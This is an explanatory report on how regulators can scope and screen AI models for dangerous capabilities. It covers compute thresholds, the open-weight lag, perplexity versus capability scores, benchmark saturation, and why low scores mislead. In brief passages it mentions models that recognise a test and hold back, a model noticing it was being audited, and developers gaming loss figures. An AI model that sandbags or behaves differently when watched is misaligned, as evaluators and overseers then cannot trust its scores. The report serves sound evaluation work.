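A small model can be dangerous because of what its developer trained it on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evaluators can ask a developer what the training data contains in a single email, and the answer can lead them to include a model that every size-based indicator would leave out.

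In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a general reasoning test might miss dangerous biological knowledge too. The data question can also miss it, because a general model that learned biology from textbooks and papers on the web has no specialised dataset to declare. The official needs some other way to notice such a model.

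### Open weights and the order of testing

The open release of weights should affect the order in which an official tests models, although Annex XIII doesn't list it as a criterion. Nobody can recall published weights, so a finding that comes after release can only help other people prepare.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the strongest open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

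This suggests testing the most capable closed models first, because anyone will probably be able to download a model with similar abilities about half a year later. If a closed model shows a dangerous hacking skill in April, the official should expect an open-weight model with similar skill around October or November. A detailed assessment of 20 staff-weeks takes two people ten weeks, which leaves about four months to warn network operators. Open-weight models come next, starting with those whose general capability scores are close to the level at which a closed model first caused concern.

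If evaluators have ruled out a dangerous capability in a closed model, a clearly weaker open-weight model may need only a light check. This holds only if they tried everything on the closed model that someone could try on a downloaded copy of the open-weight model, including fine-tuning.

The six-to-seven-month estimate applies to one index. In the tests by Vals, the restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of the objectives and DeepSeek's model 73 percent, though DeepSeek's did as well or slightly better in some runs. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to use one company's network to get into another's, and OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. An official worried about simple intrusions should assume a shorter lag than one worried about long, complicated attacks.

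The lag also depends on what the leading companies do. ChinaTalk expects that if an official holds up a closed model for testing, the gap between closed and open-weight models will change little or even widen, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. This is a forecast that nobody has yet tested.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, an open-weight model that stays half a year behind them would never qualify on capability, however dangerous it became. It would have to qualify through its compute or through Annex XIII. A scoping official has more freedom, and should compare open-weight models with a fixed level of danger.

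### General capability and the dispute over perplexity

The usual way to measure general capability is to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. This captures gains from distillation and later training that compute misses, but the score depends on who runs the tests and how. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's index, as Mantell and Stewart reported, but 174.6 on Anthropic's in-house version. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration, and its version may also combine the benchmarks differently. A threshold of 170 would include the model on Anthropic's figure and exclude it on Epoch's. It is safer to use one index, run by one organisation, consistently.

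A composite score is also available only after training, and its benchmarks become too easy for strong models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors on very large collections of data, and that developers should therefore compare models by *perplexity* instead, which measures how well a model predicts text.

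Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called *pretraining loss* when they measure it on the raw model. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three such tokens, the terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is about 0.77. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give 0.

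Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

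The measure is useful for scoping because a developer can take it before the later stages of training begin. An official who saw a sharp drop in loss would have warning of a stronger model while there was still time to prepare tests. Anthropic's published figures include an internal model from November 2026 with a loss of 0.225, when the company's strongest released model had a loss of 0.237.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki concedes. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that use different test data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measures its models on a held-out snapshot of its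 own code. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a loss of 0.237, but the companies measured them on different material, so the numbers can't show which model is better.

A shared test would largely solve the comparison problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a Microsoft executive who reported that one of the company's models scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's model splits text into tokens the same way as OpenAI's, so their scores are directly comparable. For companies that split text differently, the executive suggested measuring prediction per byte of text.

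The omission of later training is more serious. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply to OpenAI. He calls loss an excellent research tool and a good way to forecast a model's strength, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心 sets them out in detail. Much of the recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and loss on the raw model doesn't register it. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

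| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cutoff at 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 and exclude o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

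Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. A developer can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training winds down, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a capability score look worse means either selling a worse product or lying, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. He also fears that a cap on loss would push companies towards small models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. His evidence is an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. He treats this as preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

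Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough, independent estimate of how much capability improvement loss doesn't measure. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity, meaning they predicted text equally well. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the leading open-weight models (the error range is 35 to 75 percent). If the leaders gained ten points in a year, a new model with the same perplexity as last year's would score about five points higher. Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to closed models.

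Most of this debate is about whether to cap development. An official choosing models to test can tolerate more error, because a cap that lets o3 through has failed, while a testing rule that misses o3 on loss can still select it on its capability score. The official could test a model because of an unusual drop in loss, but never exclude one because of a high loss. Kaplan himself proposes keeping loss as an early warning alongside capability scores measured after training. Outsiders can run capability tests on a released model, but they can't measure the loss of a closed one, because only the developer has the raw model. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures only in November and December 2026.

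### The dual trigger

Even a perfect measure of general capability would miss a model that is modest overall but has a dangerous tendency or specialised skill. Vanschoren therefore proposes a *dual trigger* that combines capability benchmarks with *safety benchmarks*, which test directly for harmful behaviour such as helping with a cyberattack. The study is one of a set of external studies for the Commission, which hasn't adopted the study's recommendations as policy.

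The proposal has two tiers. The first is a cheap screen of all general-purpose models, using capability benchmarks and quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model needs no further testing if it falls below a set capability level, shows no warning signs on the quick tests and isn't meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure. Models above the capability level go on to more expensive safety tests aimed at specific risks, as do models meant for high-risk fields, whatever their general ability. The study doesn't specify what happens to a weak model that shows warning signs, but it presumably goes on too, since it doesn't qualify for the exemption.

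In one passage Vanschoren describes classifying models on "a combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, which could mean that a model has to meet both conditions rather than either one. Suppose that a capability benchmark flags a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safety benchmark flags it with probability 0.5, independently. Selecting models flagged by either benchmark would catch 85 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), while selecting only those flagged by both would catch 35 percent.

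Bringing in a model when either benchmark flags it takes more staff time than requiring both to agree. Suppose that, for the agency with 20 models, three of them dangerous, each benchmark also raises a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless models. If either benchmark is enough, the agency should expect to send about six models on to detailed assessment, which would take roughly 116 staff-weeks. If both must agree, it should expect to send on about one and, on average, miss two of the three dangerous models. The first rule is the better choice because it misses fewer dangerous models and requires only about one more assessment than the five the agency planned. These estimates assume that the benchmarks are independent. In reality, capable models tend to do well on tests of dangerous skill too, so adding the safety benchmark will help less than the estimates suggest.

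Safety benchmarks also need sensible thresholds. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10 percent of the time on AI Luminate, which tests how well models resist requests for dangerous or illegal help. If the official treated a 10 percent failure rate as a warning sign, a large share of models would go on to expensive testing and the screen would filter out very few. Vanschoren leaves the choice of thresholds to a group of experts from several disciplines, and suggests reviewing benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

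The initial screen also has a gap, because its quick safety tests cover manipulation and loss of control but not hacking or weapons. The scheme would exempt a small model that is unusually good at writing malware if the model fell below the general capability level, showed no warning signs and had no declared use in a sensitive field. An official who borrows the scheme should add a few quick tests of hacking and of biological and chemical knowledge to the initial screen.

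## Cheap tests that can rule a risk out

Once the official has chosen which models to scope, the quick tests should show, where possible, that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability. Evaluators can do this by giving the model an easier version of the dangerous task. As with HonestCyberEval, failure is evidence against the capability, but success shows little. In the water company example, an evaluator can give the model a map of the network, a working password and the name of a flaw in the next computer, and ask it only to get from the office computer to that one. A model that succeeds may still be unable to find the flaw or the password on its own, so the evaluator has to test it further.

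Failing the easier task can be stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the official puts the chance that a model has the capability at 20 percent. Models with the capability pass the easier task 95 percent of the time, and models without it pass 60 percent of the time. A pass raises the chance to only about 28 percent, but a failure lowers it to about 3 percent, because models without the capability fail eight times as often as models with it (40 percent against 5 percent).

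The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that capable models pass the easier task 95 percent of the time. If they passed only 60 percent of the time, as incapable models do, a failure would leave the estimate at 20 percent. Evaluators therefore need good reason to believe that any model with the dangerous capability could do the easier task, and a critic of a rule-out should examine that belief first.

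### Choosing the easier task

Some skills depend on others. A model has to identify a molecule correctly before it can reason about its properties, as OpenAI explains in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, which introduces the medicinal chemistry benchmark MedChemBench. *ChemInsight* (2026), another chemistry benchmark, pairs 203 hard multi-step reasoning questions with 50 simpler single-step ones. Of the simpler questions, 30 test whether a model recognises a molecule's structure and 20 test whether it can reason from structure to properties.

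The designers use the simple questions to explain failures on the hard ones. An official could run the simple questions first and go on to the hard ones only if the model does well. Testing would then stop after a fifth of the questions for a model that can't recognise structures.

*ChemInsight* accepts only free-form answers, which makes failure easier to recognise. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25 percent, so evaluators need many more questions to tell no knowledge from weak knowledge.

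The easier task also has to test something the attacker can't do. In the water company scenario, evaluators should make the simple corrections the developer would make and count only the failures that remain.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* builds tests of this kind into a procedure. METR wrote the template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, and left most of the numbers blank. METR describes the template on its page *Published company policies* as illustrative and not a recommendation. It is still useful to an official because it lists, in order, what a developer would have to show.

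In the first stage, a developer can treat a model as safe to develop and deploy with respect to catastrophic risk if it meets all three conditions.

The model must be below a *general capability threshold*, meaning that it scores below a level the developer sets on each of several broad benchmarks. METR's examples include MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and HumanEval, which has short programming problems. The threshold scores should be conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. METR lists 85.7 percent on MMLU and 91 percent on HumanEval for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reasoning is that a model clearly worse than early-2024 models at general tasks is unlikely to be better than them at helping with weapons.

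The model must also be below a set of *pre-hazard thresholds* on cheap tests related to particular dangers. METR gives these examples:

| Danger | Example benchmark | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | ProtocolQA, multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures | Human experts 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | BioLP-Bench, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
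| Cyberattack | eyeballvul, finding security flaws in real code | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench, programming problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

Developers should set these thresholds well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. For example, if a developer chose 15 percent on BioLP-Bench, a model that scored 16 percent would fail the condition, even though the average expert scores 38.4 percent. Developers need this margin because simple benchmarks only roughly track dangerous capabilities, as METR acknowledges.

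The first stage ends if a model exceeds the threshold on any one benchmark, so each added benchmark raises the chance of a false alarm. METR's example lists contain eight benchmarks. If a harmless model had a 5 percent chance of exceeding each threshold, independently, it would exceed at least one about 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). The real figure would be lower because a model that does badly on one benchmark tends to do badly on others.

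Finally, the developer must not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences, beyond what a typical language model receives. This condition covers small specialised models that general benchmarks would miss. METR adds that biological design tools may need evaluations that the template doesn't include.

If the model fails any of the conditions, the developer moves to the second stage, a detailed assessment. The developer looks for prerequisite tasks, which a model with the dangerous capability could almost certainly do, and then has to show that its own model "robustly" can't do them. This means the model fails even after the kind of effort a malicious person with the weights and code might make, such as fine-tuning it, giving it the best available tools, or having several copies work together. This requirement makes the second stage expensive.

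The developer can sometimes avoid part of this work by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of a model that evaluators have already tested. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, a model it had already assessed and that was stronger in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Such a comparison puts an upper limit on the risk, but it rules out a capability only if evaluators ruled it out in the comparison model.

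The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes a weaker comparison, between a coding model, CWM, and three open models of similar ability. It uses WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to weapons. CWM got 78.1 percent of the biology questions right, against 83.2 to 86.4 percent for the others. In chemistry it got 64.6 percent, against 65.9 to 76.5 percent, and its gap to the nearest model was smaller than the margin of error. The results suggest that CWM adds little to what people can already download. They don't show that CWM is harmless, because the other three models might be harmful too.

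At the end of the second stage, a committee and an outside organisation decide which capabilities the developer has ruled out. For the rest, the developer must put protections in place or halt development and deployment until it can. The developer repeats the assessment at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the same two figures to decide whether a model needed full testing. If a developer's effective compute doubles every four months, it quadruples in eight, so the six-month rule applies first.

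A developer may be unable to rule out a capability even if it hasn't shown that the model has it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its internal evaluations had shown significant advances, and expert assessments contributed to the conclusion. Under METR's template, a developer in this position would need the same protections as one that had found the capability.

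The template's reference scores are out of date. Developers behind the frontier in late 2026 can easily build models that beat the best of early 2024, and those models would go straight to the second stage. Replacing the old scores with current ones would be safe only if evaluators had found that models at the current level lack the dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that they can't assume this for hacking.

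### Precursory capabilities

METR leaves each developer to find its own prerequisite tasks. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that standards bodies write a shared list of *precursory capabilities*, the smaller skills that a model needs before it can have a dangerous capability. Pistillo calls them "but for" skills because the dangerous action is impossible without them, and orders them from basic skills to those just short of a catastrophe. A company could treat the later ones as "penultimate" red lines and commit to adding protections when a model reaches them.

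Pistillo's example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, but lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others on a network, is a simpler example. A list of the skills it requires might begin with reading the network settings of the computer the model is on and working out which other computers it can reach. The model then has to gain entry to one of them, run code there, and avoid setting off an alarm. An official could start with the basic skills and stop at the first one the model clearly lacks.

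A shared list of skills to test for would be more precise than the thresholds companies use. OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had provided it. They would probably disagree less about whether a model had reached the next computer. Outsiders could also compare companies that tested for the same skills.

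The main objection is that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write such a list, and that it would be incomplete and soon out of date. International standards usually take about three years to develop, so companies might do better to define their existing thresholds in more detail. Pistillo suggests starting with the skills that experts already agree on. Companies could agree on a first version through the Frontier Model Forum and develop the formal standard later, as an industry consortium did with a standard for the energy efficiency of servers.

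The objection about speed applies more to scores than to skills. METR's reference scores were out of date within about two years, but an attacker still has to reach a computer before running code on it. It is harder to show that a skill is indispensable. For example, finding an unknown software flaw seems necessary for lateral movement, but an attacker with a stolen password can do without one. An official who treated that skill as necessary could clear a dangerous model because it lacked the skill. Before relying on any skill in such a list, the official should pay a specialist to look for a way around it.

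### Tests that current models still fail

A screening test can rule out a risk only if the model fails it, and current models pass many of the older tests. Human experts scored 43.3 percent on the chemistry part of WMDP. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that all the leading models it tested did significantly better than the experts, and CWM, the weakest of the four models in its comparison, beat them by more than 20 points. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judged two of three prominent biological benchmarks largely saturated. The exception at the time was the Virology Capabilities Test.

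In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* when the top models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and chance could explain the differences between them. They found high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. They measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores become indistinguishable.

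For example, a benchmark might have 400 questions, with the best and fifth-best models scoring 95 and 92 percent. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, here 20, instead of the full number. R is then about 0.39 and the index about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. If the scores were 90 and 60 percent, the index would be about 0.004.

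The index would also be high if the five best models all scored around 5 percent. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the benchmark can't rank the models even though they are nowhere near solving it. Such a benchmark could still be very useful to a scoping official. If its tasks are true prerequisites and the failures aren't due to faults in the test, every current model lacks an ability that a dangerous model would need. Officials should look at the scores as well as the index.

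The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests that saturated tests can still work as a coarse filter for weak models, even when they no longer rank the best models reliably. It also reports that Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old, so an official can't assume that a recent benchmark is still hard. The figure for benchmarks more than five years old was 54.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

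Scores published in the second half of 2026 give some idea of how models do on different tests. For hacking, Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its tests. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported perfect or nearly perfect scores for the company's new model on several well-known benchmarks.

| Test | Subject | Recent results | What an official can learn from it |
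|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 | General ability | GPT-6 Astra: 98% and 99.9% (OpenAI) | Which models are clearly behind the frontier |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | GPT-6 Astra: 100% (OpenAI); Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Differences below the very top |
| OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | Hacking | Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Differences among strong models |
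| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | GPT-5.6 Sol: 58.2%; three newer models: 82.0–84.5% (OpenAI) | Differences between generations, hardly any among the newest |

These tests can distinguish between models, but that doesn't rule a capability out. MedChemBench measures skill in drug research, so a low score would be only indirect evidence about weapons. Even in a hacking test, a gap between two models shows only that one is weaker, and the weaker one may still be dangerous.

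DualChem is closer to what an official needs for chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for AI, developed it with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best reached roughly 67 percent.

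Existing chemistry tests have focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions could come from a legitimate chemist, but the answers could also help someone make a harmful substance. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. This is bad for safety, but it means low accuracy scores are less likely to be caused by refusals.

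Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more credible, but it may not keep the benchmark hard for long. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets did little to prevent saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. To use DualChem as a screen, an official would also need specialists to decide the lowest score at which a model could give a novice serious help with a chemical weapon. Without that threshold, a score as low as 40 percent can't rule the risk out.

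Evaluators can also learn more from existing tests by choosing questions carefully. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a method from educational testing to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. A question gives a²P(1 − P) units of information, where a is its sharpness and P is the model's chance of passing. If a is 2, a question that the model passes half the time gives 1 unit, and one that it passes 98 percent of the time gives about 0.08. An evaluator would need about 13 of the easier questions to learn as much as from the harder one.

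By choosing each question based on the previous answers, the researchers could estimate the full score on several benchmarks with about ten questions, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent. Those benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, so evaluators would have to repeat the work for dangerous skills. Some of that work has been done in biology. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used the same method and found that many tasks no longer give evaluators any information. A harder set still separates models, and recent gains have been largest on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risks. An official with a few days for biology should start with that harder set.

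Questions that every strong model answers correctly still give some information about the models' abilities, because models solve them in different ways. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts in which models solved easy problems correctly. They used the comparisons to predict how well the models would do on harder problems. The predictions' squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones.

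However, the judges underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which worked differently from anything in the earlier data. An official could use the method to send a model on for more testing, but shouldn't use it to clear one, since it may fail on a new kind of model. The official would also need the model's written reasoning, which companies don't always release. Without it, the error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.

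### How many failures are enough

Even with a suitable task, evaluators have to decide how many failures to require. Suppose a model attempts a prerequisite task 60 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 straight failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 4.9 percent and lower when p is higher. The evaluators can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at most about 4.9 percent.

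Evaluators need 299 attempts without a success to bring the bound down to 1 percent, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is slightly under 5 percent. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. For the 10 percent threshold that Gekker and colleagues proposed for lateral movement, 29 failures would be enough. A single success in 60 attempts would raise the bound from 4.9 to about 7.7 percent. Whether such a bound is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try unnoticed.

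The bound applies only to the task that the evaluators set. Suppose a model can reliably break into 20 percent of company networks but none of the others. If the evaluators make all 60 attempts on one network, they have an 80 percent chance of picking one that the model can't break into. They would then see 60 failures and report a success rate of at most 4.9 percent, even though the model can break into 20 percent of networks. If they make six attempts on each of ten networks, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 11 percent. With one attempt on each of 60 networks, it is less than one in 500,000.

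New tasks are therefore usually more informative than repeated attempts, although they take longer to build. Repeats are still useful if the model succeeds at a task only some of the time. A model that can always break into one network in 25 could still fail on all 60 networks in a test. That success rate may not matter much if the attacker is an employee of one water company, but it matters a great deal if a criminal group can try every utility in the country.

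The attempts also have to be independent. If a missing tool or a mistake in the instructions caused all 60 failures, the evaluators in effect have only one result. Extra attempts also can't make up for weak elicitation or for a model that recognises the test and holds back.

### What a screen costs and what it misses

An agency that screens many models also needs to know how well its screen works across all of them. Suppose it screens 200 models, 10 of which are hazardous. The screen flags 95 percent of the hazardous models, or 9.5 on average, and 20 percent of the other 190, or 38. The agency then sends about 48 models on to detailed assessment, and only one in five of them is hazardous. This doesn't necessarily mean the screen is faulty, because an agency that wants to miss few hazardous models has to accept many false alarms when most models are harmless.

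If a screen costs 1 unit and a detailed assessment 50, the agency spends 200 units on screening and 2,375 on detailed assessments, for a total of 2,575. Assessing all 200 models in detail would cost 10,000. If the test is so easy that every model passes, the agency would assess all 200 in detail and spend 10,200 units, more than it would without screening.

Now suppose the screen flags only 70 percent of the hazardous models. The agency sends 45 models to detailed assessment instead of about 48 and spends 2,450 units, about 5 percent less. The expected number of hazardous models it misses rises from 0.5 to 3. Someone looking only at the budget would see a small improvement.

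The agency could look for missed models by assessing a random sample of those it cleared, but this is expensive. With the weaker screen, 3 of the 155 cleared models would be hazardous. Assessing ten cleared models in detail would cost 500 units and have only about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one of the three.

The agency can spend less by running the screen on models that detailed assessments have already shown to be hazardous. Testing ten such models costs 10 units. A screen that catches 95 percent of hazardous models would miss three or more of the ten only about 1 percent of the time, while one that catches 70 percent would miss that many about 62 percent of the time. The agency may have trouble finding ten such models, and they need to resemble the ones it expects to see. A screen that catches every large chatbot in the set could still miss a small model trained on biological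 sequences.

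## When a low score cannot be trusted

A screen misses a hazardous model when the model scores low for a reason other than inability. For example, evaluators may have stopped it too early or counted its refusals as wrong answers. Officials can check for signs of several such causes before accepting a low score, and most of these causes can be fixed in a few weeks of work.

### Runs that stop too early

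Most tests limit the number of tokens a model can use on each task, partly to keep costs down. If the model is still making progress when it reaches the limit, the evaluators record a failure. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much the limit matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger limits than usual on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct.

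| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
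| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The margins of error on the two large gains were almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points.

The effect is especially clear in hacking. On AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges, the success rates of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in work with the testing company Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 to 50 million. Low limits cut off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million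 tokens, so every model would have scored zero for completion with a limit of 10 million.

The sign of this problem is a success rate that is still rising when the test ends. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the success rate at half the token limit from the rate at the full limit and divide by log₁₀(2), about 0.30. This gives the percentage points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens at the current pace. They treat anything under 1 point as a plateau. Suppose a model completes 4 percent of lateral-movement tasks within 5 million tokens and 6 percent within 10 million. It is gaining about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so at that pace it would reach about 10.6 percent at 50 million tokens. An official with a 10 percent threshold would have cleared the model if the test had stopped at 10 million.

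The remedy is to run at least some tasks at several token limits. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Sixty runs would cost about $600, far less than a week of staff time. AISI also wants evaluators to publish their limits so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that ended too soon.

A plateau doesn't prove that the model has reached its best, because a different setup might still improve the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one case. In its first tests on a hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several. An official with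 time for only one extra check could ask a second team to build its own setup and try ten of the failed tasks.

### Refusals counted as wrong answers

A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, unless evaluators count refusals separately. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, show how much a model's knowledge can differ from its willingness to answer. They estimated what four models knew using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

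| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Suppose an evaluator had used only the open-ended requests and marked refusals as wrong. If o1 and GPT-4o were each right 72 percent of the time when they answered, o1 would have scored about 9 percent and GPT-4o 36 percent, even though their chemistry ability was about the same. Both models are from 2024, but the same mistake is possible with any model that refuses requests.

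A low score may be misleading if the model answers a harmless wording of a question but refuses the dangerous wording or answers it only in vague generalities. The best remedy is to test a version that doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight Llama 3 models to refuse less and found that they kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions, so reducing refusals need not damage a model's knowledge. The official should still ask how often the test version refuses. Anthropic described a test version as "low-refusal" without defining the term, and Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused.

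If the company won't provide such a version, evaluators can reword the tasks in harmless terms and should leave refusals out of the count. If a model refuses 30 of 60 attempts and fails the other 30, leaving out the refusals raises the upper bound on its success rate from about 4.9 percent to about 9.5 percent. The higher bound may still be too low, because the model may have refused the tasks it could do.

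### Questions the model saw in training

Developers train models on public text that can include the questions and answers of published tests. Memorised answers raise a model's score, so they usually make it look more dangerous than it is. But they can also make a dangerous model look safe if evaluators compare it with an older model whose score was inflated this way. Suppose evaluators cleared an older model that scored 60 percent on a benchmark, and 15 of those points came from memorised answers. A new model that hasn't seen any of the questions scores 55 percent. It looks weaker, but it would score 10 points higher than the older model on questions neither had seen.

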